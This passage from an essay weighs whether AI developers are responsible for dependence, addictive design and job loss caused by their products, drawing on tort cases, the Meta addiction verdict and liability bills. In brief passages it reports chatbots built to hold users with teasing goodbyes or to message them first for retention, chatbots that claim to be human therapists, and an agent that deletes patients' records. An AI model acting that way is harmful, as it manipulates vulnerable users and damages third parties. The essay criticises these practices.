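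If many developers each make it slightly harder for a society to manage without AI, Parfit's reasoning applies to them too. But his torturers know what they are doing and produce nothing of value, whereas developers provide something people want. A small contribution to a harm can be wrong only if the harm is real, and the evidence that whole societies are losing the ability to check or replace AI is still thin. Not all the contributions are small, either. Levy reports that the states suing OpenAI say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so its defaults could matter on their own.

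Courts have sometimes divided responsibility among many companies. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women injured by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy couldn't identify which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. This approach would be hard to apply to chatbots, because they differ from one another, while the drug was the same whoever made it.

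Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who wrote about sweatshops, offered an approach that fits society-wide dependence better. She thought that when injustice arises from millions of people following accepted rules, everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change the system, and the powerful and those who benefit have to do more. She considered blame the wrong tool for such injustices. Under this approach, a developer would have to publish what it knows, support training and stop resisting reasonable rules, but it would not have to compensate everyone who forgot how to keep accounts.

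### Only governments have the authority to decide

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives who spend company money on social goals are in effect taxing people and deciding how to spend the proceeds without having been elected. An AI company that made chatbots more annoying for adults, or refused to sell agents that replace billing staff, would likewise be making social policy for millions of people who never voted for it. OpenAI told Levy that it wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

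This is a good reason to legislate, but it doesn't justify developers waiting for laws. A product needs some default before any law exists, so a developer can't leave the decision to the government. Companies will also sell many agents before the EU's postponed human oversight duties apply. And developers influence the laws they say they are waiting for. One expert in the Delphi study thought AI firms should be considered "far more responsible" to the extent that they lobby against regulation.

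Friedman's point applies more strongly to some decisions than to others. How society should support people who lose work is a political question, and developers have no special right to answer it. But they don't need a public vote to decide that a chatbot shouldn't tell teenagers it is a human therapist.

### How courts test a design

US product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A ladder with one cracked rung has a manufacturing defect, while a ladder model whose rungs are all too thin has a design defect. The American Law Institute's summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test matches two of the premises, foresight and a workable alternative, but does not consider the company's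 profits.

California courts use two tests for defective design, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about a loader that tipped over. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To weigh them, the jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what cost and drawbacks that design would have had.

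A companion app that answers a user's goodbye with a teasing hint to keep them talking would do badly on most of these points, because a plain goodbye is feasible, costs nothing and takes little away from the user. But a plaintiff must also show an injury, and staying online a little longer isn't one. Lawsuits therefore concentrate on suicides and serious mental illness, and most dependence never reaches a court.

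Causation is often the hardest part to prove, since a teenager in distress usually has several problems at once. Plaintiffs generally don't have to show that the product was the only cause. Under California's test, it has to be a substantial factor in the harm, and juries can divide fault among several parties. This gives courts a practical way to handle the problem of many hands, at least when the people and companies involved are few enough to name in a lawsuit.

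### The cases against Meta

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so such suits focus on how the companies built their products. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

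The plaintiff relied on negligence because Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California cases, had rejected product liability claims against the platforms in 2023. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to prove that the company was careless, so what the company knew matters more than it would under the *Barker* tests. A plaintiff in a chatbot case could claim either negligence or product liability, since the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let product liability claims proceed.

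MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that Meta and YouTube asked the judge to set the verdict aside or grant a new trial. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn it. Meta appealed in July and YouTube a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

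The $6 million award is trivial for companies of this size, but the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion, about a month's revenue, to settle claims by nearly every state. The agreement ended another trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and required stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

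Neither result binds another court, because the jury decided only the facts of one case and the settlement didn't resolve any legal question. A ruling on the appeals would matter more. Still, the verdict shows that a jury can accept a claim about addictive design, and that companies can't count on winning by arguing that users were free to log off. OpenAI and other chatbot developers may be more exposed to liability than Meta was, because their own models generate the replies and Section 230 may not protect them.

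The settlement is also relevant to the argument that a rival would do the same, because a company that has to be careful gains an interest in making its rivals careful too. The settlement's safety measures applied only to Meta, which soon urged competitors to adopt similar ones.

### Why job loss is different

Three of the four premises hold for agents sold to employers. Developers chose to build and market them, their leaders publicly predict job losses, and they charge for the product. The fourth fails because developers have no workable alternative that would protect the jobs, since even an AI assistant lets an employer manage with fewer people. A developer could prevent displacement only by making the product less useful or not selling it.

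An AI companion that keeps a teenager awake all night harms the person it is supposed to serve. An agent that answers billing questions well does what its buyer wanted. People lose work because it succeeds, though the buyer's customers may get shorter queues or lower prices.

Courts have long refused to treat losses from ordinary competition as a legal wrong. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and forced them to cut their fees. They lost, although nobody doubted that the new school had cost them money. If displaced workers could sue the makers of labour-saving machines, few companies would risk selling such machines.

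The Delphi experts nevertheless considered developers about as responsible for unemployment as deployers. This makes sense if they meant that developers should help, not that they are at fault. Young's approach leads to the same conclusion. Developers gain much from automation and know before anyone else which tasks their models will soon be able to do, so they have good reason to give warning and help pay for the adjustment. A tax such as the one Amodei has suggested would make them contribute without a court having to decide which agent caused which person to lose a job.

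Lost skills are an intermediate case. A student who copies homework from a chatbot deals directly with the developer's product, and GPT Tutor showed that an alternative was available. But the harm is smaller than in the companion cases and usually reversible, and the student's own choice matters more. Moral criticism seems fair when a company knows this and still makes answers the default for schoolchildren, but a lawsuit would be excessive.

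### Proposals to shift responsibility

US lawmakers have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The bill seems like it would help people such as dental patients whose records an agent deletes.

The bill would do much less about dependence. Someone who becomes attached to a chatbot is its user, not a third party. A call centre worker replaced by an AI agent is a third party, but the agent did what its buyer intended.

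A developer could object that it can't see how each customer sets up an agent. The dental practice might have switched off the safety checks and kept no backups. If the developer always paid, the practice would have less reason to be careful. One expert in the Delphi study, writing about privacy from a deployer's point of view, thought responsibility should depend on who controls the exposure, and so put deployers first. Lawmakers could answer the objection by letting patients claim from the developer, and letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless practice.

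Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care towards minors on chatbot developers and deployers. These companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, test their products for child safety and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, since companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

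Such a duty would apply before anyone gets hurt, which is its main advantage over a lawsuit. The group says that OpenAI could probably have caught failures in ChatGPT for Teens, which didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. That is plausible, because testers can check for such failures in an afternoon. It is much harder to check whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent over six months. A law could also require long-term studies, but a company would have to release the product to carry them out.

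Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed a similar duty in the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media. They feared that companies unsure of what counts as harm would remove lawful and useful material. A chatbot developer might likewise stop its product from discussing depression with teenagers. Congress could reduce this risk by naming the design features it is worried about, as New York has done, though companies could then invent new ones.

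A duty that covers only minors would not protect adults. Gabriel and colleagues, who all hold posts at Google, argue that developers should acknowledge a duty of care to anyone who might invest emotionally or financially in an AI companion. They want companies to be open about how long a product will last and to let people take their data elsewhere. These measures wouldn't prevent attachment, but they would have given GPT-4o's users a clearer idea of what they were getting attached to. Because this duty would be voluntary, it has the same weakness as the promises to the White House.

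Liability also does little for victims when the company can't pay, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. The Delphi researchers mention mandatory insurance as one way to make companies bear costs that now fall on the public. A companion app would then need insurance before launch, much as drivers need it in most countries, and an insurer would want to know about the app's time limits and age checks before setting a price. Insurers have few past claims to go on, so at first they might overcharge careful start-ups or refuse to cover them.
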